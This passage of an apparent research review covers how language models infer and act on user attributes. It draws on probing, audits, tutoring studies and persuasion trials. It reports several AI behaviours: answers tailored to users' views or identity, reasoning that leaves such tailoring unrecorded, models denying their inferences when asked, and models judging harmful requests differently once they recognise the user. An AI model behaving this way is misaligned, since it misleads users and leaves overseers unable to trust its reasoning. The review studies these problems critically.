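| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on stated clues were nearly perfect on text like their training data but lost more than half their score on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues suggest that a model represents a user differently depending on whether the user stated an attribute or the model had to infer it. A simpler explanation is that the probes learned to detect the statements themselves, which would be the same problem Garg found in the role-played conversations.

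The labels may also explain part of the gap. On natural conversations, the model's own multiple-choice guess was treated as the correct answer. The second set of probes was trained on such guesses, while the first was trained on what the prompt revealed. Even so, a score of 0.99 on stated clues is evidently a poor predictor of how well a probe will do on real conversations.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Yueru Yan, Siqi Wu and Thai Le looked for where models represent the information that leads them to personalize an answer. According to Holmov and colleagues, the study showed that activations contain this information and that changing it has a causal effect. But they also list it among the studies that introduce users through artificial clues or personas, so its findings may not extend fully to natural conversations.

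### Watching what the model assumes

Multiple-choice questions have their own weakness because they force a model to guess. A model may choose "middle income" when asked but never use that guess in an answer. Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, instead looked at the assumptions behind a model's ordinary answers. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user is in Japan. They call such an assumption a revealed belief.

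They used revealed beliefs to train a decoder, a second language model that answers open-ended questions about the first one's activations:

1. They wrote hidden instructions that reveal something about the user, such as "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month", for 80 kinds of attribute.
2. They paired each instruction with a question whose answer should depend on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.
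3. They kept only the pairs in which the model's answer showed that it had used the attribute. Another language model judged this.
4. They took the activations from the user's question, leaving out those from the instruction.
5. They gave these activations to a copy of the same model and trained it to answer questions such as "How often does the model think the user exercises?"

Step 4 partly avoids the problem of wording. A question about calories doesn't reveal how often a person exercises, so that information must have reached the activations from the earlier instruction. But the instruction stated the fact, so the decoder's success on such examples shows that the model carries forward a fact about the user, not that it inferred one.

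A harder test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had reported their own gender and other attributes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder named the user's reported gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' reported genders did. This supports the idea that such probes are trained on the wrong target. One would also expect this result if the decoder reads something that shapes the model's answers.

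The evidence from real conversations is narrow, however. To find the model's revealed belief about gender, Choi and colleagues asked it to write an encyclopedia entry and an obituary for the user, and kept only conversations where the two agreed. They found no unbiased requests for the other attributes, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. When asked directly about gender, the larger model gave the reported answer at most 26% of the time. The decoder gave it 47% of the time, which is not reliable either. The researchers suggest that asking models directly may become less reliable as models become more capable.

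### A reading that changes while the answer does not

Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the model. For example, if the model inferred that a user was Swiss, they adjusted its activations until the decoder output "Lebanon", put the adjusted activations back into the model, and checked what it then wrote about the user.

The result depended on which activations the decoder was given. A decoder given a single middle layer read user attributes about as well as one given all the layers, but only the second was good at steering. Steering with the first switched the decoder's answer to the new country but changed the model's own behavior much less. The decoder's output about the user can therefore change without a comparable change in what the model does. A tool that lets people correct what a chatbot has inferred about them would have to be tested on the chatbot's answers, since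 the tool's display could be misleading.

A decoder that is itself a language model is also hard to check, because nobody can see how it arrived at its answer. To address this, Huang, Choi and colleagues describe a later system in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) that converts the activations into a short list of concepts. The decoder has to answer from this list, which a person can read. They report that this system can also reveal user attributes.

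### Neurons for France, India and South Korea

Another approach looks for the individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, that carry an attribute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace which neurons contributed to a given output. In simplified form, each neuron's score is

score = neuron's activation × change in the output per unit of activation

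where they use a simplified version of the network to calculate the second factor. The neurons with the highest scores form a circuit. When Llama-3.1-8B named the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores, and the team picked out 23 that seemed to have clear roles. Suppressing the ones linked to Texas made the model name the capital of a different state, which suggests that the method finds neurons with identifiable jobs.

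Choi and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Llama-3.1-8B represents a user's country. They gave the model self-descriptions from users, such as one who can't start the day without kimchi stew, then had it fill in the country in an encyclopedia entry about the user. They searched the circuits by hand and found 14 neurons that pushed the answer toward France, 26 toward India and 8 toward South Korea. Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to describe other users as French. The decoder's answers changed in the same way, although it works very differently from circuit tracing and had never been trained on changes to single neurons.

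It is less certain that these neurons represent the user's nationality. They might represent France in any context, and turning them up would then make the word "France" likelier wherever a country belongs. The encyclopedia entry can't be used to distinguish these possibilities because the answer is the name of the country. A question about exchange rates would be a better test, since a model that represented the user as French should answer in euros even if nobody mentioned France. The researchers also turned the neurons up strongly, setting each to between 10% and 90% of a level that it exceeds only about once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the neurons usually do than of what they can do.

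## How answers change with who the user seems to be

Steering experiments can show that a model's internal picture of a user can change its answers, but they don't measure how much ordinary answers differ between users. Researchers measure that difference with audits, in which they ask a chatbot the same question many times, change only a clue about who is asking, and compare the answers for accuracy, refusals, tone or content.

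| What the researchers change | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A biography | "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" | People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way |
| A name | "Anthony" or "Ashley" in the chatbot's memory | The writing stays the same, though real users write differently |
| A dialect | An instruction rewritten in Singapore English | An imitation may not match how speakers write |
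| A past conversation | A real user's chat placed before the question | Topics and opinions vary along with identity |

Implicit personalization is when a chatbot changes its answer because of something it has inferred about the user, without being asked to. This is reasonable when the inferred attribute changes what a good answer would be and the chatbot has good grounds for inferring it. For example, someone who seems to live in Leeds and asks about sick pay should hear about British law. Personalization makes the service worse when the answer is less accurate, less complete or less useful to that person. An audit that only counts differences between answers can't distinguish these cases, so its findings depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

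### Stated biographies and imitated dialects

In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and SciQ, which tests scientific facts. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) recounts that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all became less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users and patronized them more often. These differences can't be justified as tailoring, because the right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it.

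Haq and Saldías tested whether models react to a user's identity or to the user stating it. They gave two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. Some requests began with a biography that described the user as White, Black or Singaporean. Others had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singapore English.

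Qwen always complied. Gemma failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 cases, but it refused outright in only 38 of them. In the rest it evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt.

| Request to Gemma | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Biography says Black | 630 |
| Biography says White or Singaporean (two conditions together) | 848 |
| No biography, African American English | 116 |
| No biography, standard English | 95 |
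| No biography, Singapore English | 16 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safety training, but judging by their counts, most of the difference seems to come from leaving out the biography. Without a biography, Gemma rarely evaded requests even in standard English, and it evaded slightly more of those in African American English. Asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is also a fairly sensible response, and not obviously a safety measure.

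The comparison among biographies is better evidence, because only one word changes. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for a user described as Black than for one described as White. Differences in content were tiny. On a measure of similarity to the original Wikipedia text, where 1 is a perfect match, responses to users described as Black scored 0.008 lower than those to users described as White.

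### Real conversations before a fixed question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of invented biographies and dialects. They took all 8,011 conversations in PRISM, which Choi and colleagues also used. These came from 1,396 users who had described themselves. The researchers placed each conversation before each test question, as though the user had gone on to ask it. The questions called for a yes, a no or a salary figure, and the right answer was supposed to be the same for every user. The medical questions asked whether a symptom needed medical attention, and a doctor checked that their right answers didn't depend on the user.

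The researchers recorded the probabilities that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to "yes" and "no". They then fitted a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect of a group from other sources of variation. For a single question, it has roughly this form, where *p* is the probability of "yes":

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + user's group + user's other attributes + type of conversation + this particular user + the chatbot in the original conversation

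The term for the particular user is needed because each person contributed nearly six conversations on average. Without it, one talkative person's unusual style could look like a trait of a whole group.

Llama 3's answers to a little under half of the medical questions showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White users. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about 5% of the questions. Some differences also went in a consistent direction across the questions on a subject.

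| Subject | Consistent differences |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | Most non-White groups were more likely than White users to be told to seek care; older users were less likely than younger ones |
| Government benefits | Women and non-binary people were less likely than men to be told they were eligible |
| Salary | Both models suggested lower salaries for non-White users than for White ones; the largest average gap for any group was just over $400 |
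| Politically charged facts | Women and Hispanic users got more liberal answers than men and White users; Black and older users got more conservative ones |

With thousands of conversations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues plot the effects of gender and ethnicity on yes-or-no answers on scales that reach only about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move an even chance of "yes" to 52.5%. They also chose the medical and legal questions about which each model was most uncertain, where a small effect is most likely to show. The results are therefore good evidence that earlier conversation affects such answers, but not that half of all medical advice changes noticeably with the user's race.

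The cause of the differences is also uncertain, because Kearney and colleagues did not separate wording from topics, opinions or direct statements of identity. The phrase "the way you talk" in the title therefore suggests a more specific cause than the study isolated. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to African Americans.

### Miso soup and clothing design

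*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests whether topics alone can shift a model's view of the user. It uses 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which a simulated user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. These are neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, and fit a stereotype in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or clothing design for women. Some users also state their identity at the start.

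The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B using internal probes and questions whose answers should depend on the user. After six rounds of conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama was asked for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture". It wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although nobody had mentioned Korea or the user's ethnicity.

Stating an identity reduced stereotyping but did not always prevent it. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another, Gemma mentioned that other gender more often in its answers to indirect questions, by 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the pair of genders. This is hard to defend as personalization, because users had stated their gender and the model partly replaced it with a guess.

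Asking the models directly would have revealed little of this. When users who had not stated an identity asked something like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues, which likewise found that models do not report implicit personalization when asked. A chatbot's claim that it knows nothing about a user's background is therefore weak evidence that its answers don't depend on a guess about that background.

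### Requests in less fluent English

Users can also get worse answers without the model inferring anything about them. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese-language requests for help with writing into English of varying quality. The study set five features of the English from 1 to 4: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. It gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5. The rating model also received a good translation of the original request, to judge whether each response gave the user what they had wanted.

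Each one-point improvement in a feature of the request raised the quality of the response by an estimated 0.04 to 0.14 points, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but requests with poor organization or limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses.

Content and mechanics mattered most, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that both affect how clearly a request comes across. A request with a low content score is vague or leaves out supporting details, and no reader could fully make up for that. Among pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse responses, which is hard to explain if models penalize people for sounding foreign. The machine translations may differ from what Chinese speakers would write, and the automatic ratings agreed only moderately with people's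 (a correlation of 0.55).

The cause may matter less to the user than the result. Using plain vocabulary can be considerate when a learner asks for an explanation. But someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application because their own English is weak gets less help if the draft has the same weakness.

### Names in ChatGPT

The largest audit comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) studied fairness toward the person using a chatbot. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* contrasts this with third-person fairness, which concerns institutions' use of AI to make decisions about others, for instance when screening résumés.

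Researchers reran the opening messages of real chats with different names in the chatbot's memory. The names were typical of men or women and of four racial groups. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering 95% of the time. With Ashley, its suggestions were split about evenly. Chatbot answers vary from one run to the next, so a single stereotyped pair could be chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated

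net rate = rate of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − rate of pairs that fit its reverse

If Ashley gets an answer about education half the time and Anthony gets one 5% of the time, a random pair of answers fits the stereotype with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and reverses it with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If raters consider every such pair harmful, the net rate is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. If the name made no difference, the net rate would be zero.

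That request was unusual. For GPT-4o mini, the main model analyzed, the net rate for gender averaged less than 1% in every domain. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six models tested, did worst. In 100,000 random English chats, the team found no significant differences in the quality of answers by gender or race. Style differed slightly. GPT-4o, acting as the rater, judged the answer for a female name to be the one in simpler language 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

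OpenAI tested its own products on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. GPT-4o did most of the rating. Its judgments of harmful gender stereotypes agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlations for racial stereotypes ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, so the gender results are more trustworthy.

### Why small averages and frequent differences can both be right

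OpenAI's result can be consistent with the differences that Kearney and colleagues found, because the two audits changed different things. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed each message under another name, keeping its wording and topic the same. They acknowledge that this method can't detect the effects of real differences in what men and women ask and how they write. Kearney and colleagues varied the whole conversation, which includes those effects but makes the cause harder to identify.

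They also averaged over different questions. In most chats, the user's identity is unlikely to affect the answer, whereas Kearney's team chose some of its questions because the models were undecided. If one chat in a hundred involved a borderline question, and identity changed the answer in 10% of those, it would change the answer in only 0.1% of all chats, though the effect on people with borderline symptoms could be serious.

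The studies also used different measures. A rater comparing two answers about a symptom would hardly notice that the chance of "see a doctor" had risen from 50% to 52%, but a statistical model fitted to thousands of probabilities can detect the change. The language models came from different developers, too. Eloundou and colleagues report that the later stages of OpenAI's training greatly reduced bias, but this may not be true of other companies' models.

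### When the model recognizes the person

A name can also identify an individual. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text it gives the model. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) tested whether knowing who the user is changes Claude models' answers. It gave the models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the public.

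The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted how it would act in a dilemma and gave its confidence that it would act that way, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers. Sonnet 5's stated confidence about its own actions was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for members of the public, and Sonnet 4.6's grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10.

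Some individuals produced much larger changes. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, another well-known figure in the group, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. These results show how a model reacts to a name, and Zhong and colleagues stress that they imply nothing about the people.

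Even for the same person, the size of the effect depended on the clue used. Suspicion toward Askell fell by 11 points when the researchers used her published email address but by only 3 when they used one constructed from her name and employer. Auditors who tested only the constructed address would have found a much weaker effect.

Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from several companies, and the drop was significant in 16. The researchers chose her because she had a large effect on Claude, so her effect isn't typical, though other identities may affect other models more. Of the 280 identities tested on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall change and Askell ranked 45th.

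The models seldom mentioned recognizing the user in their written reasoning. In the main experiment, they did so in 0.8% of the responses checked, although the researchers could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning. Older models mentioned the user's identity more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning in the runs with Askell's name, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time. Most of the confidence effect remained when the researchers turned written reasoning off, so the model didn't need to write about the user's identity to be affected by it.

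### When the inferred attribute is an opinion

Sycophancy can be understood as implicit personalization based on the user's opinions. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got more conservative answers to factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, and this may have been sycophancy. Many PRISM conversations are about values or controversies, so the models could have been responding to views that older users had expressed instead of to their age. In either case the tailoring is unjustified, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's age or views.

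Other questions have no single right answer. An official preparing for a vote on resettling refugees may want arguments for the side she favors, or may need to hear arguments for the other side. She can judge the advice better if she knows that the model tailored it to her views.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether written reasoning records the decision to do so. They wrote 100 scenarios, including one about such a vote, and gave 15 open models clues to the user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant looks up the user's files. The researchers measured

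unrecorded rate = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records a decision to tailor)

If half the answers match and the reasoning records the decision for 60% of those matches, the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Reasoning counted as recording the decision only if it included an intention to act on the preference, rather than just a mention of it.

All 15 models left the decision unrecorded more often when the clue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. They also all left it unrecorded more often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

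Some of the matching answers may not have been tailored. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored the clue and always took the same side would match the preference half the time. The actual rates, averaged over the models, were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the clue. But if models ignored clues from tools more often, a larger share of those matches would be coincidences, in which the model made no decision to tailor its answer and so had none to record. That could explain part of the gap.

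Telling models to say where their information came from and how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left more tailoring unrecorded when the clue was in the user's message.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect tailoring by reading the conversations and answers. When it could also read the reasoning, it rated an answer that followed the preference as more tailored than one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning improved its performance by at most two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and not detectably when the clue came through a tool.

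## Fitting explanations to what the user already knows

A chatbot has good reason to tailor its explanations to the user, because an explanation has to start from what the listener already understands. A good explainer has to estimate what the listener knows, what they wrongly believe and what would help them next. Suppose a child writes that 52 − 17 = 45. She can evidently subtract single digits. She probably believes that you always take the smaller digit from the larger one, since 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4 give her answer. Next she needs to learn how to borrow from the tens.

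Mistakes like hers follow patterns. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early program for diagnosing such mistakes, Brown and Burton's BUGGY. Recognizing the pattern takes more than knowing the right answer. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research in which students improved more on questions where their teachers could predict the most common wrong answer.

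### When help gets in the way

A worked example shows every step of a solution. Beginners usually learn more from studying such examples than from trying to solve problems alone. The advantage shrinks for people who already know the method, and the extra help can slow them down. Slava Kalyuga and other educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a little at a time. The steps save a beginner from searching for a method. An expert has to reconcile the same steps with a method she already has, which takes attention away from the problem. An explainer can therefore do harm by underestimating how much the listener knows, as well as by overestimating it.

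### One step of knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill from her record of answers. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either known or unknown and uses four numbers. For the child's subtraction they might be:

- 0.4, the probability that she already knows how to borrow
- 0.1, the slip rate, or the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway
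- 0.2, the guess rate, or the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly
- 0.15, the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it on this step

If she gets the next problem right, the probability that she knew the skill becomes

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

She may also have learned it just now, so the program adds that chance:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

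A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.22. The program repeats the calculation after every answer, so it can recover from a bad starting guess.

The method is weak because it uses so little of what the student does. It treats 45 the same as any other wrong answer, although 45 points to a particular misconception. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another problem in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Students in programming courses rarely succeed on their first try, often because of a typing or syntax error, so the method would never count them as having mastered anything.

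### Guessing a level from a question

Most chatbot users are never quizzed on what they know, so the chatbot has to judge their expertise from what they write. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise from the user's own messages, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Separately, it read only the chatbot's replies and rated the expertise of the user they seemed to address. The replies assumed too much expertise in 57% of conversations and too little in 4%.

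Users' satisfaction, as scored automatically, was lower when the chatbot underestimated their expertise, mostly in complex tasks. Expert-level replies were associated with higher satisfaction whatever the user's level. Novices may not have understood those replies, though, since people can be satisfied with an explanation they haven't followed. The 57% figure is also uncertain, because an expert who types a short, plain question looks like a novice.

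Novices can look like experts, too. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) studied an assistant for business software. In 1,198 earlier questions, experts had written longer messages than intermediate users and used more technical terms. But among 13 people who used the assistant during a timed exam, novices averaged 1.97 technical terms per message and experts 1.22, because the novices often copied the exam's wording. A system that relied on these clues to judge expertise could have given the novices terse, technical answers.

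*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) added typing fluency, a clue that is harder to copy. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their expertise for each question on the same five-point scale. GPT-4.1 then estimated the ratings.

| What the estimate used | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Nothing: always answering "novice" (calculated from the number of questions at each level) | 0.95 |
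| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |

The best earlier method did worse than always answering "novice", so beating it is a modest achievement. The new method also had an advantage because its prompt included ten questions by the same person, along with that person's own ratings. It did worse when the examples came from other people. Most of its accuracy came from the wording and these examples, and typing contributed less.

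### Asking instead of inferring

Park and colleagues also compared inferring a user's level with asking for it. Sixteen of the students came back and rated three answers to each of their earlier questions, 522 in all. Answers that ignored expertise averaged 3.59 out of 5 for satisfaction. Answers based on the level the student had stated averaged 4.01, and those based on the inferred level averaged 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly.

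This is good evidence that people like answers pitched at their level, but weaker evidence that a chatbot doesn't need to ask what that level is, because by default the inference depended on ten earlier answers to that same question. With 16 people, the test could also have missed a real difference, and it didn't measure what anyone learned.

A third option is to let users set the level of each answer. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people a chatbot with a slider for complexity, and 13 of them valued the control. When using the ordinary version, seven people typed the level they wanted. A slider also lets a person change the level when they are an expert on one question and a novice on the next.

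Whichever method a chatbot uses, it has to revise its estimate of what the user knows, and models don't revise assumptions reliably. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarizes findings that models commit to an early misreading of an unclear request and struggle to recover. According to *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), a model may acknowledge a correction and still answer from its original interpretation. These findings are about what a request means, and models may handle guesses about a user's level differently. If those guesses persist in the same way, a user who writes "I'm a nurse, you can be technical" might get an acknowledgment followed by another beginner's explanation.

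In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes that systems keep several explicit hypotheses about what a user knows and believes, each with a level of confidence. For example, an assistant that noticed a patient had not mentioned her medication would consider that she might have forgotten it, might think she had taken it, or might be avoiding the subject, and could then ask. This would make a wrong guess easier to find and correct, but the proposal has no experimental results yet.

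### Different content or only different words

A correct estimate of what a user knows helps only if the model fits its explanation to it. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who weren't told the intended level identified it about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They identified it 79% of the time for explanations that the researchers had picked from the web, though these covered only 40 questions. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to suit high-school readers. In a second experiment, learners rated GPT-4's explanations as 20% less suited to their needs than the ones from the web.

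Newer models still have trouble fitting explanations to what the reader knows. Panigrahi and August asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to answer 98 scientific questions, writing five versions of each answer for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. In the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of uncommon words rose with every step up in expertise for 46% of the questions, and the number of separate facts did so for 33%. This is a strict standard, since all four steps would show a rise only 6% of the time if each were a coin toss. But every model's answers got longer at every step for most questions, so the versions for more expert readers were often longer without containing more information.

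An answer's content can also change much more than its reading level. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 500 academic questions, with and without a statement that the user had a disability, such as "I am blind and use a screen reader". Using a screen reader doesn't suggest that someone knows less physics, yet with the disability statement, one model's answer about the Higgs boson lost nearly all of its formal theory and gained metaphors such as an "invisible medium". On average, adding the statement lowered the reading level by less than one school grade, but about 70% of the technical content in the original answers had no close match in the new ones.

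The 70% probably overstates the harm. Two answers to the same question always differ somewhat, and this measure counts a missing passage as a loss even if the new answer contains something equally technical. Similarly, the study's count of mathematical notation would fall if a model spelled out a formula in words. Human raters who knew the subjects preferred the original answers, which is better evidence that the new ones were worse. The models also talked down to users who mentioned a disability, for instance by offering to simplify further, but the average change in tone was small.

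People who claim expertise may get less content as well. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking while posing as users of different ages and backgrounds. Out of seven basic kinds of fact, five of the models mentioned fewer to self-described experts than to novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mentioned an average of 4.17 to novices and 2.74 to experts. Leaving out what a pharmacist already knows may be sensible, given the expertise reversal effect. It is riskier when the claim of expertise is weak, as with one "expert" who was a 16-year-old clinic volunteer. The invented users also differed in smoking history and occupation, so expertise may not be the only cause.

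Simplifying an explanation can make it less accurate, which is a separate problem from models answering less accurately when users seem less educated. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes a persistent trade-off in medical text, where easier versions often contain errors or leave out important points. For example, changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" makes the sentence easier to read but the claim stronger. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that in a shared test of systems that rewrote medical abstracts in plain language, the most fluent systems were generally also among the more factual. Those systems had the original abstract to work from, but a chatbot answering from memory has no source text to check its answer against.

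### Finding the misconception

To help the child who wrote 45, a tutor has to notice the mistake and work out its cause. Models can be good at the first and bad at the second. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested whether small open models could identify the misconception behind each of 220 mathematical errors from 55 options. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes but never got more than 25.5% of the diagnoses right.

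Models may also diagnose too readily. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), they tended to attribute students' difficulties to gaps in conceptual understanding, even when the evidence supported no diagnosis. One student's answer stopped partway through a division, so the human reference contained no diagnosis, but the models agreed that the student had a conceptual gap. Checking one model against another would not have caught this error, because the models shared a bias.

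Models seem to have the opposite problem when grading. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that in an undergraduate software engineering course, models flagged misconceptions in only 5% to 7% of cases, substantially less often than human instructors. A model that has to explain an error will name some cause, but it may not look for one when grading.

Finding the misconceptions of a whole class is easier than finding those of one student, because many students' answers reveal which errors are common. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) used quiz data from 3,802 enrollments in biomedical courses, and experts gave an "Excellent" rating to 93.8% of the misconceptions a model identified. But the model was given the correct answers, expert explanations and common mistakes. The ratings also only show that the misconceptions were plausible for the class, not that any particular student held them.

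### What students learned

Learners can do well with a chatbot's help but learn little, so the most useful trials test them without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2023 trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. Those who had an AI coding tool did 1.67 standard deviations better during practice, but no better on a test without it immediately afterward.

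Too much help may be part of the reason. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 university students and found that over 95% explained the material or solved the problem outright. A student who needed only a hint would seldom have got one. But the amount of help added little to predictions of later exam scores once the researchers accounted for earlier grades and how students conversed, so this explanation remains unproven.

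AI tutors can do as well as human ones. In *StudentBench* (2026), with 2,383 participants, AI tutoring and expert human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils helped by LearnLM, a model tuned for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Neither comparison shows how much of the benefit came from fitting the help to the student, because an AI tutor also differs from a human one in speed, patience and knowledge.

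The trial by Chung and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of adapting teaching to what a student already knows. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course, all with the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, a program chose the difficulty of each problem from an estimate of the student's mastery and speed of learning. It updated the estimate using a language model's judgments of how many serious attempts the student had made and how productive the student's conversations with the chatbot were. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

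Both groups had the same chatbot, so access to AI can't explain the difference. But the program adapted which problem came next, not how the chatbot explained it. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the gain came from greater engagement, so the estimates may have helped mainly by keeping students practicing.

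## Trials of persuasion fitted to the person

In politics, tailoring a message to what is known about each voter is called microtargeting. For example, a campaigner might talk about schools to a parent of young children and about pensions to a retiree. This used to be expensive because someone had to profile each voter and write each version. Language models can do both cheaply, but that matters for persuasion only if tailored messages change more minds than generic ones.

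### Isolating the effect of personal information

Comparing a chatbot with a human persuader can't settle this, because the two differ in too many ways. A better trial uses the same model and topic throughout and changes only what the model knows about the person:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, for example that students should wear school uniforms.
2. The researchers randomly choose whether the model receives facts about that participant.
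3. The model argues for a position it has been given.
4. The participant rates the statement again.

The quantity of interest, after adjusting for the first ratings, is

effect of personalization = average final agreement with the facts − average final agreement without them

A model that isn't given facts about the participant can still learn about them from what they write during the conversation. The difference between models with and without the facts therefore measures the benefit of having them in advance, which may be less than the full benefit of tailoring.

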